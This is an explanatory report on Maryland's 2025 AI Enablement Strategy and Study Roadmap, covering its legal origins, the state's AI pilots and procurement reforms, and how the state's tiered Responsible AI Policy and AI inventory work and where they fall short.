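# Maryland's 2025 AI Enablement Strategy and AI Study Roadmap under Governor Wes Moore

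## What did Maryland publish, when, and on whose orders?

The *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap* (2025) is a 17-page memo about how Maryland's state government would adopt artificial intelligence (AI), control its risks and study its effects. Its author is the Governor's AI Subcabinet, a group of department heads and senior officials who coordinate the state's AI policy. The Subcabinet addressed it to Governor Wes Moore and the General Assembly, Maryland's legislature.

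The Subcabinet acted on two instructions. On 8 January 2024, Moore signed an executive order on AI ("the order"), a directive to the agencies under the governor's control. That spring, the legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 ("the Governance Act"), which required the Subcabinet to submit a roadmap of studies by a fixed date.

### One memo, announced on 14 January 2025

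The strategy and the roadmap are two parts of the same memo, whose title state officials mostly shortened to "AI roadmap". The four or so pages of strategy have five parts: firmer governance of AI, better data, more experiments, more training and expertise, and a programme of studies. Plans for those studies fill most of the other pages. They cover twelve areas that the Subcabinet called "critical domains", such as the workforce, schools and elections. The last page or so is an outlook for 2026.

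Only the study plans had a legal deadline. The Governance Act also gives the Subcabinet an ongoing duty to develop strategy, but sets no deadline for it.

Two PDF copies are on the website of the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT), which provides the Subcabinet's staff. They are the same edition, although the state's senior adviser on AI had promised that the memo would "remain a living document". They differ only in the contents list, where one copy correctly puts the start of the closing chapter on page 16 and the other puts it on page 14.

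The memo is undated, but in a press release on 14 January 2025, Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Strategy & Study Roadmap Submitted to the Maryland General Assembly* (2025), DoIT and the Subcabinet announced that they "have submitted" it. The Maryland Association of Counties reported this to local governments the same day, in MACo's *AI Strategy & Study Roadmap Submitted to the Maryland General Assembly* (2025).

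The legal deadline was 1 December 2024. "Have submitted" could mean that the memo was delivered before the announcement, but neither the release nor the memo gives an earlier date, and the trade press reported that it was submitted on the day of the announcement (StateScoop's *Maryland's 2025 AI roadmap targets 12 'critical domains' for growth* (2025) is the fullest report). On that evidence, the memo was 44 days late. DoIT did not mention the deadline in its release and gave no reason for missing it.

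### The order of January 2024

Moore signed the order two days before the legislature opened its annual 90-day session. The order came in a package with a new digital service team, a cybersecurity task force and a push to make state websites accessible to people with disabilities. The Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Announces Action to Transform Maryland Executive Branch Digital Services* describes the order's purpose as directing "foundational work". At the news conference, Moore said the announcements "mark the beginning of our work, not the end" and that legislation on AI would follow, according to FOX 5 DC's *Gov. Wes Moore signs executive order for ethical AI use in Maryland*.

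Maryland borrows its definition of AI from federal law. The Maryland State Archives' *Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet* page, an entry in the state manual, defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information from machines and people, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to work out options for information or action. The definition is broad enough to cover both chatbots and a simple statistical model that scores benefit applications, which an agency might have run for years without calling it AI. The Governance Act uses almost the same wording.

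The order then sets six principles for the state's use of AI:

- Fairness and equity: AI systems can reproduce bias, and the state must guard against discrimination.
- Innovation: the state should look for ways to improve its services with AI.
- Privacy: protection of personal data belongs in the design of a system from the start.
- Safety, security and resiliency: the state should find and reduce dangers to people, infrastructure and data, and its AI tools should withstand attack.
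- Validity and reliability: a system should do what the state bought it to do, accurately, and keep doing it.
- Transparency, accountability and explainability: the state should disclose where it uses AI, keep people answerable for it, and be able to explain the results.

Five of these mainly restrain the use of AI. Innovation encourages it, since an agency that never uses AI would easily satisfy the other five but fail this one. The order describes the combination as "responsible and productive" use, and the Subcabinet later grouped its work in the memo under those two adjectives.

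The order created the AI Subcabinet, chaired by the Secretary of Information Technology, to apply the principles and write an action plan. According to the Archives' summary, the plan had to set out, at a minimum, a path to policies, contracts and playbooks that would hold purchased AI tools to the principles. It also had to include an approach and a timeline for building risk assessments into state processes, a move towards continuous monitoring, and regular legal analysis of how AI affects existing law. The Subcabinet was to draw on outside guidance, such as the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

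The order also directed the Subcabinet to find and offer AI training for state employees, particularly on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and to explore short stints in government for people from universities and industry. The Subcabinet was to oversee studies of critical domains, with recommendations to the governor and the legislature. DoIT was to help agencies choose and run pilots and proofs of concept (small trials that test whether a technology works before the state commits to it), and the Department of General Services was to write a reusable guide to buying such trials.

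The memo covers many of the same topics, though the Subcabinet never calls it the action plan. In October 2025, the Archives still described that plan as "to be devised." This is weak evidence that no plan existed, since the phrase may have carried over from the order.

### Timelines without a budget

The first public criticism came on the day of the signing and was mild. Senator Katie Fry Hester, a Democrat who co-chaired the legislature's joint committee on cybersecurity, information technology and biotechnology, called the order "vision setting" and the six principles "pretty good". But she told Maryland Matters, in *Moore announces focus on AI, updating state computer systems*, that "things with timelines and budgets move more quickly around here". The order left the Subcabinet to work out the timeline.

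On funding, Katie Savage, the Secretary of Information Technology, said agencies already had budgets for major IT projects. Hester estimated that modernising the state's old computer systems would cost billions over ten years, whereas the state had budgeted an average of $65.3 million between fiscal 2015 and 2024, none of it for AI. Maryland Matters also reported that the administration had not yet explained what data AI tools might collect from residents and had not immediately addressed how police might use the technology.

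Hester was then the lead sponsor of the bill that became the Governance Act. It had its first reading on 2 February 2024, less than four weeks after the order. The Senate passed it 45–0 on 15 March, the House of Delegates passed an amended version 136–0 on 4 April, and the Senate accepted the amendments 45–0 the next day. Moore signed it on 9 May, and it took effect on 1 July.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024) put the Subcabinet into statute, so a later governor could not abolish it by withdrawing the order. It also required DoIT to adopt policies for high-risk AI by 1 December 2024, the day the roadmap was due, and set deadlines for agencies to list and assess such systems. The latest of these deadlines in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* is 1 July 2027.

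As introduced, the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 818* allowed, but did not require, the governor to include up to $3 million a year in the state budget for the Subcabinet's partnerships and contracts. Legislators removed that provision. It can mistakenly appear to be law in copied text because the official PDF of the Act shows deleted passages with a line through them, and copying the text removes the line. The last provision of the codified section, which both FindLaw and CounselStack reproduce, gives the governor a general duty to provide the Subcabinet with "sufficient resources".

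The clause was probably gone by the time the bill left the Senate. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) on the Senate's version mentions sufficient resources but no specific sum. It estimates that the bill would cost the general fund at least $1.8 million in fiscal 2025 and about $1.9 million a year after that. Of the first year's money, $1.5 million would go to outside AI consultants, because state salaries were too low to hire regular staff with that expertise. The estimate also covers two new DoIT staff, one full-time specialist and one graduate student on contract. The estimate did not appropriate any money. Hester got the timelines into law but left the funding to the ordinary budget.

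### What the roadmap had to contain

The bill as introduced was much more demanding about the studies. By 1 December 2024 the Subcabinet would have had to deliver an interim report with recommendations on the risks and opportunities of AI in eleven areas. Since the law took effect in July, that meant five months to produce findings on everything from hospitals to courts. Legislators settled for plans. Under the final text the Subcabinet had to submit, by the same date, a roadmap with four components:

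- a plan to study each topic that the Act lists;
- a ranking of the topics by priority, with the method behind the ranking;
- a list of the people and organisations who should take part in each study;
- a projected timeline for each study.

The memo has the plans, the participants and the timelines, but no ranking.

Legislators reduced what the bill required but added topics to study. They added elections, including the spread of misinformation, and racial and other diversity in AI contracts and training. They also added public safety to the criminal justice item, which brought in the police uses that the order's announcement had left open. The final Act lists fourteen items for study. The Subcabinet regrouped them into twelve domains without dropping any. It merged three items on jobs, training and hiring into "workforce", merged two on contracts into "procurement", and split criminal justice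 from public safety.

In the memo, the Subcabinet promised to share the studies' results by December 2025, a year after the original bill would have required recommendations. So the January 2025 document contains almost no findings about AI in Maryland. It would be unfair to fault the Subcabinet for that, because the legislature had asked for plans.

### Who wrote it, and what Moore did

The memo names no individual author, but the Subcabinet's membership shows who was responsible for it. The Maryland State Archives' *AI Subcabinet* (2024) entry listed eight members. The Governance Act provides for ten, plus any other cabinet members the governor appoints, and by October 2025 the Archives listed all ten.

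| Seat | 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Information Technology (chair) | Katie Savage | Katie Savage |
| Secretary of Budget and Management | Helene Grady | Jake Weissmann (acting) |
| Secretary of Commerce | Kevin Anderson | Harry Coker Jr. |
| Secretary of General Services | Atif Chaudhry | Atif Chaudhry |
| Secretary of Labor | Portia Wu | Portia Wu |
| Director, Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Adam Flasch | Travis Nelson |
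| Chief Privacy Officer | Caterina Pangilinan | Caterina Pangilinan |
| Chief Data Officer | Natalie Evans Harris | Natalie Evans Harris |
| Chief Information Security Officer | not listed | James Saunders (acting) |
| Senior Advisor for Responsible AI | not listed | Nishant Shah |

In practice, the membership was a little broader. DoIT's release also quotes Shawn Fritz-Rushing, an assistant state superintendent at the education department, as a member.

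Of these people, Savage and Shah did the most to shape the memo, as far as the public record shows. Savage chaired the Subcabinet and ran the department that staffed it. Shah was a member by the time of the announcement and led the state's AI enablement team, which DoIT said coordinated and carried out the strategy. In a later report to the legislature, the Subcabinet credited Shah with getting the group working after the Act took effect.

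Shah told StateScoop that the memo came out of roughly two months of meetings with department heads, academics, industry experts and community organisers. The aim was to find "data, trends and voices" particular to Maryland, because the research from national think tanks, which Shah praised, was not rooted in the state's own assets and infrastructure. The enablement team had three people at that point and was still defining its charter.

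Moore signed the order that created the Subcabinet and the Act that made the roadmap compulsory, then received the result. Nothing in the memo or the release suggests that Moore drafted any of it. Throughout 2024, Moore also sat on the AI Safety and Security Board, which advised the federal Department of Homeland Security. The department consulted the board on a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Subcabinet chose that framework as the starting point for Maryland's own infrastructure study.

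## What uses of AI did the strategy promote, and which pilots followed?

The Maryland Governor's AI Subcabinet used "AI enablement" to mean getting state agencies ready to use AI to improve results for residents and to handle its side effects, so the term covers data, skills and purchasing as well as AI tools. The Subcabinet cautioned that AI is "not a panacea or short term fix for systemic issues".

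The Subcabinet did not define "productive" use, but its examples make it fairly clear that it meant getting agencies to use AI. The examples were small trials, outside partnerships, a new AI team at DoIT and a "community of practice" in which staff from different agencies share experience. It listed safeguards, such as guidelines and an inventory of AI systems, under "responsible" use.

The memo describes 2024 as the year of foundations. Agencies ran some initial proofs of concept, including at the Department of the Environment, on the state's open data website and at MDThink, the technology platform for health and social services. Some also tried ready-made AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Subcabinet still called the state's use of AI "relatively minimal" and wanted 2025 to be a year of experiments. Of the strategy's five parts, the three most directly about using AI are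 data, experiments and the state's "AI IQ", meaning what staff know and what expertise they can call on. The other two are governance and the studies.

### Plans without numbers

The Subcabinet called good data the core requirement for everything else. It planned to give agencies tools for testing the risks of using a dataset with AI, and a catalogue showing which data AI tools may use. Agencies would also get synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, so that a team could test a benefits tool, for example, without using real case files. A new Authoritative Data Sources programme would identify the state's most important datasets, write a standard for "AI-readiness" and bring those datasets up to it. The memo does not name the datasets or specify what the standard would require.

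The Subcabinet admitted that the 2024 approach to experiments had been "opportunistic" and promised more structure. Agencies would try off-the-shelf tools to see which were worth the cost, hold workshops and hackathons (short events where teams build prototypes), and buy proofs of concept for specific problems. A statewide "sandbox", a test environment kept apart from live systems, would let staff experiment without waiting for a central project. The Subcabinet also promised guides for turning a successful trial into a permanent service, including when to build or buy a tool and how to avoid depending on a single supplier.

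Staff could already take free online AI courses through InnovateUS, a training provider for public servants. The Subcabinet wanted more staff to take them and planned a Maryland Data Academy to teach how data shapes AI systems. Students and researchers from Maryland's universities would join agency projects as interns, fellows or short-term experts.

The Subcabinet attached no figures to these plans. It wanted to raise the percentage of staff taking AI courses, but gave neither the current percentage nor a target. It also didn't specify a budget or how many pilots, datasets or placements it wanted. This makes it hard for the strategy to fail, since a few extra enrolments would count as progress on training.

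The data plans are also the hardest to follow up. On 12 February 2026, two DoIT managers and an adviser at the Department of Labor briefed a state Senate committee on the year's progress. Their slides, *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Bell, Maffeo and Mo, 2026), covered tools, interns and grants but did not mention the Data Academy or the Authoritative Data Sources programme.

### How an agency buys a trial

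The Governance Act had already given agencies a route for buying trials, called competitive proof of concept procurement. It covers any good, service or technology, not only AI. In the codified text that FindLaw reproduces, current to January 2025, the route runs as follows:

1. **Approval.** The head of the agency decides that a trial is in the agency's best interests, then asks the Secretary of Information Technology to approve it.
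2. **Agreement with DoIT.** The Secretary may approve only if the agency has, or can get, the staff, expertise and technology to manage the trial. The agency must also sign a memorandum of understanding that commits it to regular status updates and to supplying whatever DoIT needs to judge the result.
3. **Solicitation.** The agency invites proposals. It states the scope, the expected length of the trial, the number of awards and the factors, including price, on which it will choose. It posts the invitation on the state's online marketplace, with an exception for some purchases under $15,000.
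4. **Trial.** After discussions with bidders, and samples or demonstrations if it wants them, the agency may award one or more contracts for the trial.
5. **Option to proceed.** A vendor that won a trial contract may bid on the contract for full implementation.

That last step did not guarantee a successful vendor a wider rollout. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services (2026), the Attorney General's office advised that the law allowed only tests and pilots, and that a proof of concept was not a purchasing method in its own right. An agency therefore had to run the trial under an existing purchasing method, then hold a separate procurement before rolling out the product. The Maryland Department of General Services, which was in charge of the reform, conceded in its March 2026 testimony to senators, *HB 261*, that the framework "is not functioning as designed".

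The Maryland General Assembly's *State Procurement* (2026), which took effect on 1 June 2026, rewrote the section to make the proof of concept a separate purchasing method. A single solicitation can now run from first demonstration to full deployment, and the agency can award the final contract to a vendor whose product it has tested. The state's Chief Procurement Officer must approve each use of the method, and agencies must post every solicitation, whatever its value. The change removes a delay, but rival vendors no longer get a second chance to compete on price.

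Throughout 2025, the year of experiments, the purpose-built route did not extend beyond the trial. This may have had little effect on the best-known pilots, because state staff built several of them on software the state already had, and outside funders supported others.

### The tools that reached users

The pilot with the most published evidence is a chatbot for SUN Bucks, a program that helps families buy groceries in the summer if their children get free or reduced-price school meals. The chatbot answers questions in English and Spanish and runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude. Bell and colleagues reported that it had 17,000 users and 48,000 interactions between its launch in June 2025 and the February briefing, an average of just under three interactions per user. More than 16,000 of those users had come by late October, so the chatbot was mostly a summer service.

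Nishant Shah, then the state's senior adviser on AI, said the state's benefits team had found that the chatbot answered correctly in 97 percent of scenarios, according to Government Technology's *Maryland Expands AI Integration Across State Government*. The article does not give the number of scenarios or explain who chose them, and test questions can be easier than the ones parents ask. Shah also said the tool was "saving significant staff time", but gave no estimate.

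*Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, links the chatbot to the "more than 600,000 Marylanders" who received SUN Bucks. This figure, often cited alongside the chatbot, includes everyone who received the benefit, most of whom cannot have used the chatbot.

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, has the widest reach. Google Cloud's *Maryland and Google Public Sector Partner to Accelerate Statewide AI Adoption* (2025) announced the rollout across 59 agencies on 29 October 2025. Nearly 43,000 employees had access, and about 12,500 of them, or 29 percent, were active users. The state paid nothing extra for the software because it already subscribed to Google's office tools, though Shah pointed out that training and compliance still cost money. Agencies chose whether to turn Gemini on. In StateTech's *Inside Maryland DoIT's Demos, Not Memos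 Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lauren Maffeo, one of the DoIT managers at the February briefing, described adoption as "consent-based" and named meeting transcription as one of the most helpful early uses.

The best evidence that Gemini saves money comes from the Department of the Environment. The department used Gemini for internal work on water infrastructure grant applications instead of buying a vendor's product, and Shah put the saving at more than $400,000. That estimate covers only one avoided purchase, and Shah did not explain how the department had priced the alternative. The state has not published a measure of time saved across the 12,500 active users. In June 2026, Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Moore Names Boyce to Lead Responsible AI Efforts* (2026) still used the usage figures from October.

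Staff at the Department of Budget and Management used Gemini to build an assistant for people driving state vehicles. Drivers who need an oil change or new brakes can ask it for a nearby state-approved garage. According to the Governor's Office release *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption*, the assistant "is forecast to save the state $1 million to $1.5 million per year". In the same release, Moore spoke of AI "saving taxpayers millions through smarter fleet management", as if the savings had already been made. The state has not published the number of drivers who use the assistant or any measured savings.

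The evidence for smaller tools is even thinner. DoIT built one that turns videos of public meetings into documents and summaries, and the Governor's Innovation Team built Legi-Assist, which helps staff review legislation. The State of Maryland's *AI Case Studies* describes both tools but reports no results. The same team's Community Business Compass, which uses AI to help direct state funding to high-need communities, had more than 11,000 active users and had guided $10 million, according to the Maryland State Innovation Team's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026). This shows the tool influenced spending, but not that the money did more good than it would have otherwise.

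The promised student placements began with 17 interns, who worked on AI projects at various agencies. One intern built a chatbot to sort public comments, and the host agency planned to deploy it once it passed quality tests. DoIT also won funding from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, to hire an AI engineering director for two years. The state has not reported any time or money saved by the interns' projects.

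### Outside money and a central lab

Two grants from the Public Benefit Innovation Fund, totaling just over $2.6 million over two years, pay for AI work on public benefits. The fund received more than 400 applications and made seven awards. *Maryland Secures AI Grants to Strengthen Delivery of Public Services*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, shows how the money is divided.

The larger grant, $1.45 million, goes to the Department of Labor, which will use it to test tools that help staff navigate complex regulations, process documents and train on simulated cases.

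The other, worth $1.2 million, is for tools that check whether people meet the work requirements for SNAP (federal food aid) and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). A 2025 federal law extended those requirements, and the governor's office expects this to affect up to 80,000 Marylanders on food aid and about 300,000 on Medicaid. Maryland shares the project with other states. Nava, a company that will help run the pilots, also names the American Public Human Services Association as a partner (Nava, 2025).

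Neither grant has produced published results, though the state plans to measure them for at least the work-requirement tools. It will track how long people take to submit their information, ask community organisations for feedback and assess the accuracy of the administrative process, according to Governing. Accuracy matters more for these tools than for a chatbot that explains a grocery benefit, because a wrong answer could cause someone to lose food aid or health insurance.

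Moore announced a broader partnership, with Anthropic, on 13 November 2025 (Axios, *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits*, 2025). A Claude-based assistant would help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and cash assistance, and point them to other programmes they might qualify for. Caseworkers would use Claude to check documents, more than 150,000 of which the state processes by hand each month, according to Anthropic. Engineers from a second company, Percepta, would work on permits and licences. They had already spent several months helping to build an online portal for environmental site assessments, which developers need before they can finance and build.

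The Rockefeller Foundation supports the partnership with strategic planning, according to Government Technology. The governor's office and Anthropic gave no price or target for faster decisions in their announcements, and neither the state nor the companies have published results from the new work. The state could use the 150,000 documents as a starting point for measuring time saved if it records how long the checks take now.

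At the end of May 2026, Moore launched the AI Innovation Lab inside DoIT, giving agencies the kind of sandbox the memo had proposed. Under the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Innovation Lab Service Agreement*, an agency gets a free pilot with a fixed end date and up to six months in the sandbox. The lab supplies software licences, ready-made set-ups for common uses such as chatbots and document processing, and red teaming, in which specialists attack a tool to find its weaknesses before the public does. No results from the lab's pilots have appeared so far.

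### Against the memo's aims for 2026

The Subcabinet ended the memo with themes for 2026, assuming the 2025 strategy succeeded. One was to give the "entire State workforce" affordable access to AI tools in "key, validated productivity categories". The Gemini rollout provided much of this access within a year, but validation lags behind because the state has shown a saving for only one department's task, not for any category of work. Most employees with access were not active users, so wider access alone would probably change little.

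Another theme was to move more successful trials into everyday service and avoid "dozens of PoCs taking resources but not yielding benefits". The SUN Bucks chatbot went from trial to everyday service. The 2026 purchasing law and the lab both address the problem directly. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Innovation Lab* page promises agencies realistic estimates of the money and staff a tool will require after the free pilot ends. But the state has not published how many trials it has started, dropped or turned into permanent services, so nobody outside government can tell whether fewer now end without producing benefits.

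The Subcabinet also wanted to prepare for "agentic systems", meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. State officials call the fleet assistant an agent, but it only recommends a garage and leaves the rest to the driver, so it is a poor test of whether Maryland could manage software that acts by itself, such as a system that books the repair and pays the bill. The lab's sandbox and red teaming are more relevant preparation, but they arrived only in mid-2026.

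## How does the state check AI systems against the order's principles?

Until 2025, Maryland mostly relied on its existing risk reviews to catch problems with AI. In the memo, the Maryland Governor's AI Subcabinet called these reviews "sufficient" for the little AI that agencies were using. This claim was hard to check because the subcabinet gave no count of systems reviewed or problems found, and the state had only just collected its first inventory of AI systems.

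The Subcabinet expected AI to need more scrutiny as requests grew, and promised "a more formal AI governance framework" to make agencies follow the order's six principles. It planned to build the framework into the existing processes for purchasing and software intake. In software intake, DoIT reviews the technology an agency wants to use. The Subcabinet would start with a basic version of the framework and improve it over the year, and agencies could add rules for their own fields.

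### A policy with legal force

The main result was *The State of Maryland’s Responsible AI Policy* (2025), which the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) issued on 23 May 2025. DoIT's *The State of Maryland’s Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) explains how to apply it. The policy came 173 days after the Governance Act's deadline of 1 December 2024 for policies on high-risk AI. In the meantime, agencies had interim guidelines on generative AI and an early version of the intake process.

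The Act makes the policy binding. Since 1 July 2025, the Maryland Code has barred agencies from buying or deploying a new AI system that does not comply with DoIT's policies, though the section sets no penalty. The Maryland General Assembly exempted the Attorney General, the Comptroller and the Treasurer, but required them to write compatible policies by 1 June 2025, nine days after DoIT issued its policy.

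The policy covers every AI system that an executive agency uses or is considering, and it applies to both staff and contractors. Each agency must appoint an AI lead, who takes the agency's projects through DoIT's review.

### Four tiers of risk

The safeguards depend on how much harm a system could do:

| Tier | What it covers | DoIT's examples | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Extreme risks that no safeguard can offset | Mass tracking by facial recognition without legal authority; social scoring | Not use the system |
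| High | Significant effects on people or critical government operations | Deciding who gets Medicaid; recommending suspects to police | Complete an impact assessment before deployment, reduce the risks, monitor the system and keep people involved in critical decisions |
| Limited | Moderate or low impact, with a person making any important decision | A public chatbot for common questions; an internal performance dashboard | Pass intake, disclose the use of AI and run basic tests of accuracy and fairness |
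| Minimal | Negligible risk | Spam filters; grammar checkers | Pass the standard reviews, with no special approval for AI |

Maryland sorts its data into four levels: public, internal, confidential (such as health, financial and student records) and restricted (such as criminal justice and federal tax information). The policy also treats any system that uses confidential or restricted data as high-risk. Read literally, this rule covers a tool that only summarises a caseworker's confidential notes, even though such a tool has little power over anyone.

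DoIT also listed five prohibited uses:

- live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, without a person's knowledge or meaningful consent;
- using computer vision to classify people's emotions;
- social scoring;
- manipulating people's thinking or behaviour;
- fully automated decisions that fall in the unacceptable tier.

Some of these bans are narrower than they look. The biometric ban covers only live identification, so police could still search recorded footage for a face, although that would probably count as high-risk. The ban on automated decisions adds nothing, because it applies only to uses that the policy already forbids. It would not automatically cover software that refused food aid without human involvement, where the main protection is the high-risk tier's requirement that humans oversee critical decisions.

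Read literally, the definition of social scoring could cover any tool that checks an applicant's income over time, because it includes tracking and classifying people by their "socioeconomic status". DoIT evidently does not read it that way, since it gives benefits eligibility as an example of a permitted, high-risk use.

### How a benefits tool would pass through intake

Suppose an agency wants a tool that decides whether people qualify for Medicaid or housing assistance. Under DoIT's guidance, it would go through these steps:

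1. **Request.** The agency describes the problem, the expected benefits and how it will measure success. It should do this while it is planning the purchase, since intake and procurement are meant to run in parallel.
2. **Classification.** The agency proposes a risk tier. The tool would use confidential personal and financial records, and a mistake could cost someone health insurance, so it is high-risk. An agency that is unsure should ask DoIT or choose the higher tier.
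3. **Assessment.** The agency completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the state's form of impact assessment, and a separate assessment of privacy. It can submit the first of these with its request.
4. **Review.** DoIT and the agency look for risks and ways to reduce them. DoIT may ask for a proof of concept or specific privacy measures.
5. **Conditional approval.** DoIT might approve only a trial, or allow full deployment on condition that the agency monitors the tool continuously.
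6. **Monitoring.** The agency tracks accuracy and errors, checks samples of decisions for bias and gives users a way to report problems. It must be ready to switch the tool off.
7. **Reassessment.** The agency repeats the impact assessment at least once a year. The Act requires "regular" assessments and leaves the interval to the Subcabinet.

DoIT did not specify how accurate a high-risk tool must be, or how much its error rates may differ between groups. The agency proposes its own measures of success, and DoIT can challenge them during the review. DoIT's sample request, for a limited-risk chatbot, sets a target of at least 90 percent correct answers. A benefits tool with 90 percent accuracy would get 1,000 of every 10,000 decisions wrong.

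If someone notifies DoIT that a high-risk AI system may have caused harm, the Maryland Code requires the department to notify the people it finds were affected and explain any options for opting out. But applicants are unlikely to report a refusal if they do not know that AI played a part in it. Although DoIT can require disclosure during intake, its standard safeguards for high-risk tools do not include telling applicants that AI helped decide their case.

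A tool can be high-risk even if it uses no private data. DoIT's example is software that uses public data to predict crime hotspots and direct police to them. Past crime records partly reflect where officers were already patrolling. If the software sends more officers to the same streets, they may record more crime there, which then seems to confirm the prediction. The relevant safeguards are bias testing before launch and later audits of where the tool sends police, since encryption and access controls would not address this problem.

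### Six principles become seven

DoIT wrote that it had "drawn and expanded" the policy's principles from the order. The table compares the policy's principles with the version of the order's principles in the State of Maryland's *Using AI Responsibly*.

| Order | Policy | Main rules behind it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and equity | Equity | Bias testing for high-risk AI; basic fairness tests for limited-risk AI | The list of protected characteristics, such as race and disability, is gone |
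| Innovation | Human-centred design | Agencies must state a tool's expected benefits at intake | Innovation is now one factor in evaluating a service |
| Privacy | Privacy | Data levels help set the risk tier; high-risk tools need a privacy assessment | The focus is on unauthorised access, with less on how the state collects data |
| Safety, security and resiliency | Security and safety | Bans on unacceptable uses; security measures; incident reports to DoIT | Risks to society and the environment are now explicit |
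| Validity and reliability | Effectiveness | Measures of success at intake; monitoring after launch | Very little |
| Transparency, accountability and explainability | Transparency, and accountability as a separate principle | Public inventory; technical documentation; an AI lead in each agency; human oversight | Systems must be "understandable", but their individual results need not be explained |

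The loss of the protected characteristics probably matters least, because agencies must still obey state and federal discrimination law.

The innovation principle changed more. The order committed the state to exploring ways to improve services with AI, whereas under the policy agencies are only asked to consider "innovation potential" when they develop or deploy a system. An agency that never uses AI could now satisfy all seven principles. The strategy instead encourages agencies to use AI through its pilots and training.

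Under the order, the results of AI systems should be explainable to both oversight bodies and residents. The AI policy instead calls for an understandable, documented account of the system, its data and the rules for its use. Someone refused housing assistance might therefore learn what information the tool generally considers, but not why it produced the result in their case. The policy does not entitle applicants to reasons, though other laws on benefits may.

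The order called for regular analysis of how AI affects existing law, but the memo's five-part strategy does not appear to include it. The Subcabinet promised to follow existing legal requirements and included the Attorney General's office in a few of the planned studies. Neither step is a continuing review of whether the law needs to change.

### Decisions left to agencies

Agencies have a reason to classify their own systems too low. A limited-risk tool may go straight to development or purchasing, while a high-risk one needs extra assessments and a deeper review. DoIT guards against this by checking the proposed tier, and it can withhold approval. But the documents include no process for settling disagreements, and an agency that plays down a tool's effects may still get a lighter review. DoIT also had little capacity to catch such cases at the start. StateScoop reported that its AI enablement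 team had three people when the memo came out.

Agencies can also get AI through a software update. The policy requires them to put any "new or modified" AI use through intake. *Request Software or Technology*, the current instructions from the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT), allows agencies to use AI features added to software DoIT has already approved, as long as they follow the policy. Agencies that handle personal information can book advice from the AI team, but the instructions do not require it. This approach is sensible for a new grammar checker, but riskier if a case-management system gains a feature that ranks benefit applicants, because the agency might start using it before anyone has assigned a risk tier.

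The rule on shutting systems down is the weakest. If an AI system stops being useful to residents or is found to pose an unacceptable risk, the agency must stop using it unless the agency head makes an exception. The agency head must first review the effects on services and inform the Subcabinet, but does not need its approval. The policy sets no time limit for the exception and does not require the agency to publish it. An agency head can therefore keep using a system whose unacceptable risk emerges later, even though DoIT bans such systems "entirely" at intake.

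Some flexibility is reasonable, since switching off a benefits system overnight could delay payments to thousands of people. A separate rule in the policy covers that case. It lets an agency keep a service going to avoid serious disruption if the agency gives DoIT a plan to fix the problem, notifies affected people and lets them opt out. The agency head's exception is broader than this rule, and requiring DoIT's approval for the exception would be a simple way to tighten it.

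### An inventory without risk levels

The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) compiles the public inventory from an annual software survey and intake requests, according to its *AI Inventory*. The published list, the State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases*, has about 130 entries, arranged by agency. The Act requires only high-risk systems to be listed, but the list also includes everyday tools such as Grammarly.

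It is less useful for finding the dangerous ones. Under the codified section that FindLaw reproduces, agencies must report seven things about each high-risk system. The public list gives its name and purpose, and a companion page, the State of Maryland's *Systems and Software in Use*, adds the vendor and capabilities. Neither page covers the other three:

- whether the system had an impact assessment before deployment;
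- whether it makes decisions itself or supports a person's decision;
- what its latest assessment found.

DoIT may hold this information without publishing it. The Act requires a public statewide inventory but does not expressly require every item to appear there. Either way, residents cannot tell which systems the state considers high-risk. Plausible candidates include software that public defenders use to examine video evidence and a planned tool for processing civil rights complaints. The companion page also lists a system for analysing documents submitted for benefits programmes, and gives its vendor as "TBD". This system has no entry in the list of uses, so readers cannot tell which agency it belongs to.

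The list also has basic errors. An entry titled "Predictive Healthcare Analytics" describes Zoom transcribing public meetings, and one titled "Financial Fraud Analysis" is about counting logins to Claude. Some entries are not uses of AI. In one from the health department, someone wanted to turn off the AI features in Gmail. Agencies are supposed to add uses once they are live, yet many entries describe what an agency "intends" to do. No entry names the SUN Bucks chatbot or the assistant for drivers of state vehicles, two of the state's best-known AI tools.

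The State Police have no entry either. DoIT must withhold information that could compromise the security of state systems, so the State Police may use AI that is not listed.

### Missing definitions and late deadlines

The Act left two important definitions to DoIT. Under *Md. Code, State Fin. & Proc. § 3.5-801*, high-risk AI means AI that poses a risk to people or communities "as defined under regulations" that the department adopts, and an impact assessment is an assessment made under those regulations. When DoIT's guidance explains high-risk AI, it cites the Act but no regulation. It is unclear whether the department has adopted one.

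The gap is manageable for high-risk AI. The Maryland Code covers systems whose results are significantly likely to affect civil rights, equal opportunities, privacy or access to critical resources, as well as systems that could significantly affect human safety or critical infrastructure. The benefits tool would qualify as high-risk under either the Act or the policy.

The Act has no such fallback for impact assessments. Legislators deleted a definition that called for a "documented risk-based evaluation" and left the details to the regulations. In practice, DoIT's assessment form supplies those details, but the department can change a form more easily than a regulation, which normally requires public notice and comment.

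By law, agencies still have until 31 December 2026 to assess high-risk systems bought on or after 1 February 2026, and until 1 July 2027 to assess older systems. Legislators moved these deadlines back from 31 December 2025 and 1 February 2027, respectively, while the bill was in progress.

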